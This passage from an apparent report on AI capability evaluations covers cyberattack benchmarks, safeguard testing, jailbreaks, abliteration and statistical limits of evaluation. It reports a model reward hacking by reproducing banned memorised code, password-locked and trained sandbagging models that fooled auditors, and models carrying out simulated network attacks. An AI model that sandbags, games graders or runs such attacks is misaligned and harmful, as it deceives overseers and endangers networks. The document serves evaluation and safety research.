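At the lower end of the interval, ten attempts would produce at least one success only 2.5 per cent of the time:

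1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.0025

At the upper end, ten attempts would produce no more than one success only 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.445

Kimi K3 might therefore complete the attack almost half the time, or only once in 400 attempts. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2 cost about $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, an attacker would spend about $100 per success at the upper end of the interval and about $18,000 at the lower end. Neither sum would deter a serious criminal group, but in a real company each failed attempt could also alert the defenders.

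The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is also less certain than it looks from the counts of completed attacks. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as one success against six about 6 per cent of the time. For one against seven, the figure is about 2 per cent. Kimi K3 also did much worse on average steps and on ExploitBench, so the evaluators have stronger grounds for ranking it lower than the counts alone would give them.

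UK AISI / CAISI conclude from the completed run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. This goes beyond the evidence of one success in one simulated network. The evaluators acknowledge that the simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Those differences matter less for a claim about weakly defended networks. But the builders also deliberately included a complete route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

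A second evaluator, the security research firm Irregular, reached a compatible result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 sustained long attacks much better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the same challenges. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution. Different tests run by different firms, unlike repeats of the same test, can strengthen the case that an ability extends beyond one benchmark.

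#### What the safeguards did

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This is also an existence claim. It concerns what the service lets a user do, so hosted access is a good way to test it. Unless Moonshot gave the evaluators a special account, an ordinary customer who sent the same requests would probably have received the same help.

For the American figures, by contrast, the evaluators tested models with system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. A success therefore shows that the model can do a task, but not that a customer could get it to do so.

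Releasing a model's weights makes favourable findings about its safeguards much less useful. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) tested how well the model resisted prompts written to get around its safeguards, but warned that people who run an open model themselves can circumvent the safeguards anyway. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards let attacks through still matters after the release of its weights. If the safeguards had blocked every attack, the public would have learned little from that result about what downloaded copies would do.

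### How an apparent success can mislead

In hacking tests, a crash can look like a success. The blog post *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) cites a paper on CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, in which manual checking reduced 759 raw crashes to nine confirmed new flaws. Several crashes can share a cause, so the other 750 weren't necessarily all worthless, but counting each crash as a discovery would have given a total more than 80 times too high.

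Automatic graders make mistakes too. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, when Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, it used only graders that accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Evaluators can check their own graders the same way before a test, using one attack that they know works and one that they know doesn't.

#### Leaked answers

A model can succeed because it has already seen the answer. ExploitBench is public, and developers' training data may include fixes for the flaws it uses or explanations of them. A model with web access could also look these up during the test. Z.ai reports on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that in one 41-task test it let the model reach only essential sites, such as those for installing basic tools, to prevent cheating. That stops the model from searching for answers, but it could still remember them from training.

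A working attack shows that the system can produce an attack on that flaw, even if the model memorised it. The attack still threatens anyone who hasn't fixed the flaw. But a memorised attack doesn't show that the model could attack a flaw nobody has written about.

To test this broader claim, evaluators can use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, write new tasks and keep them private, or alter known ones so that a memorised answer no longer works. Hosted access weakens the first two checks because testers usually have to rely on the developer to say when training ended, and a private task is no longer fully private once they send it to the developer's server.

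#### Cheating

Irregular found a subtler problem with memory when it tested GLM-5.3 using the model's public weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused nothing in 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open model.

In separate tests, the researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for differences between it and the altered version. The researchers reviewed transcripts with the help of an AI agent and found that remembered code had contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined.

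In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding that the model had already made, so it doesn't follow that 80 per cent of the successes were false. Using remembered code broke no rule in those tests, but it weakens the conclusion that the model could find such flaws in unfamiliar code, such as a company's private software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

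The model did cheat in a third set of tests. The researchers had explicitly banned it from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by evading a constraint that the task depends on. A grader that checked only the answers would have passed these runs. The violations do not cast direct doubt on the three completed attacks, which came from different tests.

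Testers can catch this kind of cheating by reading the transcripts as well as the scores. They need to see the model's working but not its weights, so evaluators with hosted access could have made the same discovery. GLM-5.3 wrote out the code it remembered, but another model might recall code in reasoning that the developer's interface hides, and the tester would see only a correct answer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking for the full reasoning, or by using code they wrote themselves and never published.

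#### Hidden help from the host

The developer's server can also do part of a task before the tester sees a reply, for example by searching the web, running code, or making several attempts and returning the best one. These are ordinary features of commercial services, so a developer could leave one on without meaning to deceive anyone. No published government assessment appears to describe such a case, though a tester might easily miss one.

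Hidden help could change a result considerably. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 per cent of attempts, and the server makes eight attempts and returns one that works, if any does. The tester would see a success rate of 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 per cent, and would mistake it for the model's success rate on a single attempt.

If evaluators get a model to produce an attack through the developer's service, they can conclude that the service can produce it, even if the service helped the model, because a criminal who uses the same service gets the same help. But they couldn't assume that a downloaded copy of the model would do as well without that help.

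Evaluators can ask the developer for a written list of everything that runs between the request and the reply. They can also test for some kinds of help themselves, for example by putting a made-up phrase on a new web page and asking the model about it. If the model answers correctly, the server has probably searched the web. Unusually long delays could indicate repeated attempts, although a busy server can also cause them.

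The best way to check whether extra software on a developer's service inflated a model's scores is to run the same tasks outside that service. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models it compared in July, so such software could not have inflated those scores. Running a model elsewhere is much easier once its weights are public. For a closed model, evaluators could ask the developer to serve it on a system with no added tools, but they would have to trust that the developer had done so.

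#### Repeating the result

Because anyone can run an open model, outsiders can check even a claim by a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that a rival's model is dangerous. It reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated cases. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

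The American centre's own assessment, published 12 days earlier, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic had announced the first version of Mythos about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so the two accounts are consistent. Outsiders can't check a government's finding about a closed model in this way unless the developer gives them access.

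### Adverse findings from a drug maker's records

Drug regulators also establish faults without a visit. The FDA has sent targeted records requests to makers of hand sanitiser, some of which contained poisonous methanol, and similar requests about cough syrups contaminated with toxic solvents. It has issued warning letters and import alerts when companies didn't respond or gave inadequate answers. GAO reports that the FDA plans to keep remote assessments mainly for targeted use now that inspections have resumed.

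These findings can be as solid as a successful hacking test, but they are often narrower than they look. Take three invented warning letters about a cough syrup:

- **The company never replied.** Refusing to provide the records is itself a violation of the drug law, so the FDA can prove this violation without knowing anything about the syrup. The letter leaves open whether the syrup is contaminated.
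- **The company replied, but its records include no test of an ingredient for the toxic solvent.** The FDA can say that the company failed to document a required test. It can't say that the ingredient contained the solvent, or that the rest of the records are genuine.
- **The FDA's laboratory found the solvent in a bottle.** This proves contamination, but only of that bottle. The letter leaves open how many others are affected and how the solvent got in.

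The contaminated bottle is most like a model that breaks into a test computer. The incomplete records are like a developer's safety report that omits a test the developer had promised to run. That omission would show a gap in the developer's work, but not that the model is dangerous.

AI testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary, so a developer that declines to answer a question breaks no rule. It may simply want to protect a trade secret.

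The FDA can also act on a narrow finding without first proving a broader one. If a company doesn't respond to the agency, the FDA can put its syrup under an import alert before anyone knows whether any of it is contaminated. The American AI centre can publish its findings, but it has no comparable power to keep a model off the market while the developer produces the missing evidence.

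## Claims that a model cannot do something

When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The difference matters because an attacker who tries harder, or differently, might succeed. Evaluators can make three claims of very different strength from the same failures:

- "The model did not do this in our tests." The transcripts prove this, whatever access the testers had.
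- "The model cannot do this with this much effort." The evaluators have to specify the effort, including the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools and any further training. They also need evidence that they used it well, for example that the same methods bring out abilities they know other models have.
- "The model cannot do this." This covers every prompt, tool and training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

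Testing can't prove an unqualified claim that a model cannot do something. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues consider a model to have an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For a translation task, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. Testers can't try every reasonable prompt, so they may always have missed one that works. The definition also leaves out abilities that appear only after further training, which someone with the weights could still bring out.

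Even with the weights, evaluators currently can't prove the unqualified claim that a large language model cannot do something, because nobody understands the weights of such a model well enough. They could prove it for a toy model that prices flats using two weights, since anyone who looks at those weights can see that the model will never write a cyberattack.

### What zero successes show

Evaluators can put a number on "did not", if certain assumptions hold. Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* in each of *n* independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5 per cent:

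(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true success rate were above this bound, *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Kimi K3 attempted 41 ExploitBench tasks and never reached the last stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The upper bound on its success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 7 per cent. A model with a 7 per cent success rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so the result doesn't rule out that the model would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

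This bound holds even if some tasks are harder than others. It then applies to the average success rate, because for any given average, 41 straight failures are most likely when all the rates are equal. However, the bound covers only those 41 tasks, attempted the way the evaluators attempted them.

The evaluators would need a random sample of flaws to extend the bound to other software flaws. A drug laboratory can draw tablets at random from a batch, so if 20 tablets are all clean, it can conclude that at most about 14 per cent of the batch is contaminated. ExploitBench's flaws all come from one piece of software, V8, and its builders chose them because they suited a benchmark. The failures may also share a cause. If every complete attack on V8 requires one trick that Kimi K3 lacks, the 41 failures amount to little more than one independent trial, for which the bound is 95 per cent.

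Weak elicitation makes the bound misleading in a different way. If a model needs 400 messages to build an attack and the testers stop it after 300, it will fail every time. More attempts will push the bound towards zero, even if the model would succeed in a third of attempts with a longer limit. The calculation is still correct for the 300-message limit, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that limit.

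#### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) addresses generalizing from tested tasks to untested ones. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Keller and colleagues demonstrate their methods on 22 models that they reached through interfaces, so evaluators can use these methods without access to a model's weights.

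The distinction matters when every attempt fails. Suppose testers had given Kimi K3 ten attempts at each of the 41 tasks and all 410 had failed. The upper bound on its average success rate on those tasks would fall to 0.7 per cent. But the testers would have seen only 41 flaws. If the model could reliably exploit 7 per cent of all similar flaws, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that a random sample of 41 would contain none it could exploit.

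More generally, suppose testers make *k* attempts at each of *n* randomly chosen questions. The variance of their estimate of generalized accuracy is:

τ²/*n* + *w*/(*nk*)

Here τ² is the variance of the success rate between questions, and *w* is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Making more attempts at each question reduces *w*/(*nk*) but leaves τ²/*n* unchanged, so once *w*/(*nk*) is small, only adding questions makes the estimate much more precise.

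Two benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how consistently models answer the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. The models tended to get the same question about reading simple tables right or wrong each time, but they were less consistent on questions about logical fallacies. If hacking tasks resemble the fallacy questions, an attacker gains a lot by retrying a failed task.

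Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. It often gives narrower margins of error, but it relies on extra assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check. But no statistical method can correct for weak elicitation, because the transcripts don't show what the AI model would have done with better tools.

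### Why tests underestimate models

#### Refusals

A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, just as a model that can't do the task would. Suppose model A can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a third of the tasks at random, while model B can solve 50 per cent and refuses none. Customers would get correct solutions to 40 per cent of the tasks from A and 50 per cent from B, although A is the more capable model.

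This is why CAISI, the American centre, tests closed American models with their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the aim as reducing refusals and measuring maximal capabilities. The refusals that developers had trained into the models remained, however, so even these scores may be too low. Evaluators who have a model's weights can edit the weights to remove trained refusals, which is called abliteration, but CAISI did not do this to any model, including the open ones.

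A comparison is uneven when evaluators test American models with their safeguards off and another model through its public service. Refusals can only lower the other model's score, so if it scores higher, the evaluators can be confident that it is more capable on those tasks. If it scores lower, refusals may account for part of the gap. Kimi K3 scored lower than the American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably explain little of the gap.

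The comparison also doesn't show which public service gives a criminal more help. Evaluators have to switch the American safeguards back on to find that out. CAISI did this in a separate test, which counted how many messages each model completed on ExploitBench tasks before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten tasks.

Testers who have only the public service can rephrase or repeat a request that the model refuses. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, AISI got past the refusals with a few more attempts. Testers can also use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, but this can distort the measurement. In CAISI's tests with malicious hacking questions, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A tester who jailbreaks a model may therefore underestimate what it knows. If the developer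 cooperates, testers can avoid most of this problem by using a helpful-only version with the classifiers off.

#### Small budgets

A model may fail because the testers stopped it too soon. They can check for this by plotting its progress against the tokens it used. If progress is still rising at the token limit, the limit is probably too low. On the 32-step simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This suggests that a slightly higher limit would not have helped much. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

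AISI also checked whether its limit affected a ranking. It first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then used its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed models. This supports the ranking, but the larger budget could have raised every model's score. A claim that a model "cannot" solve a task therefore still needs a stated limit.

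Token limits set by different evaluators can be hard to compare because evaluators may count tokens differently. CAISI allows 1 million "weighted" tokens for each task in one of its hacking benchmarks. It counts output tokens in full, adds 23 per cent of new input tokens, and then adds 2 per cent of all input tokens, including text that the model processes again. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and processes 20 million input tokens, of which 400,000 are new, therefore uses 692,000 weighted tokens, although a simple count would give over 20 million.

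Testers with hosted access can buy more tokens if their token budget is too small, unless the developer limits how fast they can send requests or gives them only a few days. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on commercial products can prevent testers from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful.

#### Weak prompts and tools

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's score even when the question stays the same. To test GLM-5.2 on mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The prompt contains no mathematics, so the model already had ability that the lower scores did not show.

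Tools and other settings can have a similar effect. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in one assessment and 24 per cent in its later assessment of Kimi K3, without explaining the difference. That difference wouldn't change GLM-5.2's ranking against a model that scores 76 per cent, but it could matter if a legal threshold were set at 23 per cent.

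Hosted access is usually good enough for this kind of elicitation, because the agent software and tools run on the testers' computers and only the model runs on the developer's. Testers mainly lack time and knowledge of the model. The developer may know which prompts and tools suit it, and Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators these details when an accurate result is important. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't tailor its methods to them.

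#### Missing further training

Further training can change a model's abilities much more than a new prompt can. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The blog post *GLM-5.3* quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's basic training on large amounts of text. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

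An evaluator who had measured GLM-5.2 perfectly in June would therefore have been wrong to conclude that nobody could get much better hacking out of the same base model. The example is extreme because Z.ai probably spent far more on training than an evaluator could, and training on that scale can teach a model new skills as well as bring out existing ones. But anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so evaluators who make claims about what attackers could do with it have to state how much training they considered.

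Most customers of a closed model can't do this training, so evaluators can leave it out of a claim about what customers can get from the service, unless the developer also sells training. Evaluators still need to account for it in claims about the developer's own staff or anyone who steals the weights.

Testers can't train a model through ordinary hosted access, but structured access lets them send example answers and have the developer's computers adjust a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues classify this as grey-box access when the developer doesn't filter the examples. A developer's refusal to share its weights therefore isn't a sufficient reason to skip this kind of test.

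### Sandbagging and hidden abilities

A model that deliberately fails may give the same wrong answers as a weaker model performing at its full ability. Researchers study this problem by building models with a hidden ability and testing whether various methods recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in *password-locked* models, then tried to recover them without using the password. For coding, they trained a 7-billion-weight model to write good programs when its prompt contained the password and to imitate a 1-billion-weight model when it didn't. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from.

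Poor examples recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training rewards the good ones. This requires a way to recognise good answers, but no good examples to copy. It often recovered most of the ability, but was less reliable than training on good examples. That could be a problem for evaluators of the strongest models, because nobody can write a good example of a task that only the model can do. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the attempts that would reveal its ability.

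#### The British detection exercise

AISI and two partners later tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, though the team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

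The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal signals, but they weren't allowed to train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. They wrongly suspected all three harmless models and declared only one model fit for release, which was a sandbagger. It had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that the team found nothing suspicious in its answers.

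Internal signals pointed to deception in this model, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on them. The investigators had the weights from the start, so the exercise is not a clean comparison of hosted access with access to weights. Their main methods in this phase, reading transcripts and changing prompts, require only hosted access, and both led them to wrong conclusions. In an easier trial round, the same kinds of methods had caught one of two sandbaggers without falsely flagging a harmless model, so testers with hosted access may still catch clumsy sandbagging.

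The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct example was more effective than this result suggests. It exposed the sandbagger that the team had praised, and a later analysis found that it would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it underperformed, but the team ran out of time to try this on that model.

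Training also improved some of the harmless models, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This is less of a problem for claims that a model cannot do something. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write cyberattacks can train it and measure the result without deciding why it scored lower before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even without a reliable way to detect it yet.

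Experiments with locked models measure sensitivity, which had to be assumed in the drug-plant calculation. But five models and one team of investigators are far too few to give a reliable figure. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model that chose to sandbag for its own reasons might be harder to unlock than one researchers had trained to sandbag.

#### Later results

Evaluators may be able to recover hidden abilities without any training if they can edit a model's internal state while it runs. At each step of its computation, a model has an internal state, *h*, which is a long list of numbers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared the average state when a model answered honestly with the average state when it sandbagged. The difference gives a direction, *v*, of length 1. They then moved the state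 along *v* to *t*, its usual position in honest answers, and left the rest of the state unchanged:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

In one small model, the state was at −28 along this direction when the model was locked and at +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low as the researchers moved the state towards the honest position, then rose sharply about 60 per cent of the way there. This could explain why earlier researchers, who had moved the state only slightly, failed to unlock such models.

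The method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the difference between locked and unlocked performance in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered only 44 per cent in one model from an earlier study, and it failed on models with a defence called circuit-breaking, which redirects the internal state every time the model runs.

To find the honest position, Le and colleagues needed a few examples of the model answering honestly. For the password-locked models, they got these by using the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. The method might be more practical if the model underperforms only when it recognises a test, because evaluators could get honest answers by disguising their questions. The researchers trained one such model, and the method recovered 99 per cent of its hidden performance.

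Training on correct examples remains the standard approach to eliciting sandbagged capabilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) calls it the most widely adopted method and uses it as a strong baseline for new techniques. Testers who can only send prompts can neither train the model nor edit its internal states. A developer could allow both through its interface, but until it does, evaluators have little basis for ruling out skilful sandbagging.

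### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

When governments rank models, they also claim that the lower-ranked model can't match the leader. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from China, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

#### How CAISI measured the lag

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table leaves out a smaller American model, GPT-5.4 mini, which it also tested.

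| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
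| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability:

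*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated model abilities and benchmark difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each field equal weight. It then plotted ability against release date to estimate how much earlier American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months before DeepSeek's model.

On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

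#### Why other estimates differ

The statistical margin of error on DeepSeek's score is only 28 points either way. If the American frontier rose steadily from about 800 to 1,260 points over those eight months, it gained almost 60 points a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since it accounts for most of the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight.

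CAISI's choice of benchmarks is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. Two of CAISI's benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, also aren't public, so developers are less likely to have trained on the answers.

The large gaps are all on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests. On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5, and on four of them it beat Opus 4.6, which CAISI rated about 200 points higher overall. Readers can't see this pattern from a single ability score. Several of these six benchmarks are also so easy for current models that the results hardly distinguish one model from another.

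DeepSeek's model scored 74 per cent on the public software benchmark and 44 per cent on PortBench, the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, which has a similar overall rating, scored 73 and 41 per cent. PortBench may simply be harder for models at this level, so the gap between DeepSeek's scores is not enough to show that its model had seen answers to the public tests.

Other evaluators found different lags. Mozilla put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a leading closed model released five months earlier. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier in hacking even then. These estimates don't contradict CAISI's, because they cover different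 models or abilities.

#### What the lag supports

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so the developer could not have filtered the replies. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a serious error in the setup unlikely, at least for answering questions. It gave all the models the same agent software and token budgets, which is fair in one sense, but the same software can suit one model better than another. CAISI doesn't report any further training of DeepSeek's model, even though it had the weights, so the score measures the model as released.

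The evidence therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that in April 2026, with CAISI's tools and budgets, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on average about as well on these tests as the best American models of eight months earlier. A government can use this to judge roughly how competitive Chinese developers are. It doesn't justify inferring that the model lacks all the dangerous abilities American models gained in those eight months, because an average of mathematics, science and software scores can conceal a strength in one area. When CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, it matched the model's overall ability to that of an American model released six months earlier, but its hacking ability to that of one released only four months earlier.

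The lag between closed and open models also poorly predicts how long defenders have to prepare. AISI warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Developers of open models might take much longer to match a sudden advance, or might catch up quickly through better training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

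## Claims about which model was tested

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro from downloaded weights, so it knew which model it was testing. Evaluators who use a developer's service know only the name the developer gives the model. Their conclusions apply to the system that customers or the developer's staff use only if it is the same one the evaluators tested, and only for as long as it stays the same.

If that assumption is wrong, an existence claim still holds for the service, but evaluators may attribute it to the wrong model. An absence claim can lose all its support, because a weaker model's failures are not evidence that a stronger one would fail.

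### How the tested system can differ from the one in use

- The service may run another model under the same name, such as a smaller one that costs less.
- It may run compressed weights. Companies save memory by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. A weight of 3,127 might become 3,100, for example.
- The developer may update the model without announcing it.
- A router may send each request to one of several models, for example to a cheaper one when traffic is heavy.
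- The developer may change the system prompt, the standing instructions that its server adds to every request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. The explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.
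- The developer may treat the evaluators' account differently from customers' accounts.

Few of these require the developer to act in bad faith. In 2025, software faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Developers also treat evaluators differently by agreement, for example by switching off safeguards for a test.

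Routing matters most in long tasks. If a service sends 10 per cent of requests to a weaker model, the score on a set of short questions will fall only slightly. But an attack on a simulated network might take 300 messages. The weaker model would answer about 30 of them, and one bad decision could ruin the attempt.

#### Drug plants with separate lines

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a plant has more than one production line. FDA officials told GAO that plants in China and India are more likely than European ones to make drugs for the European and American markets on separate lines or in separate buildings. An accurate report by a European inspector on such a plant can be useless to the FDA because it covers only the line that makes drugs for Europe.

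An FDA investigator who visits the plant can ask to see the American line. A visit helps much less if the company also makes the drug at a site it never declared, because the investigator doesn't know to go there. Regulators' lists of plants can also be wrong for innocent reasons. During the FDA's trial of unannounced inspections in India, investigators began one inspection and found that the plant had gone out of business.

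### How to compare two sets of outputs

Evaluators can test statistically whether two sets of replies probably came from the same system. The usual measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied to language models. It requires a rule *k* that scores how similar two replies are. If *x* and *x*′ are replies from a trusted copy of the model, and *y* and *y*′ are replies from the service, then:

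MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same system, replies are as similar between the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose an evaluator asks a trusted copy and a service to name a fruit, five times each. The trusted copy answers "apple" four times and "pear" once, while the service answers "apple" once and "pear" four times. The similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

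1. Among the trusted copy's answers, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.6.
2. The service's answers also have an average similarity of 0.6.
3. Of the 25 pairs with one answer from each set, 8 match, which gives 0.32.
4. The estimated MMD is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.56.

To judge whether 0.56 is large, the evaluator can use a *permutation test*. She pools the ten answers and calculates the MMD for each of the 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five. If both sets came from the same system, the original division was as likely as any other. The MMD is at least 0.56 in 52 of the divisions, so the *p*-value is 52/252, or about 0.21. A single system would therefore produce a difference at least this large about a fifth of the time.

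Five answers are too few to show a difference. With 50 answers from each source in the same proportions, the *p*-value would be far below one in a million. A sample that size can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so a computer tries perhaps a thousand at random.

Long replies almost never match completely, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same character or word piece. This works well with small samples, but it compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, one model might answer "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while a second model answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" equally often. Each word is equally common at each position in both models' answers, so the MMD is zero even though the two models never give the same answer.

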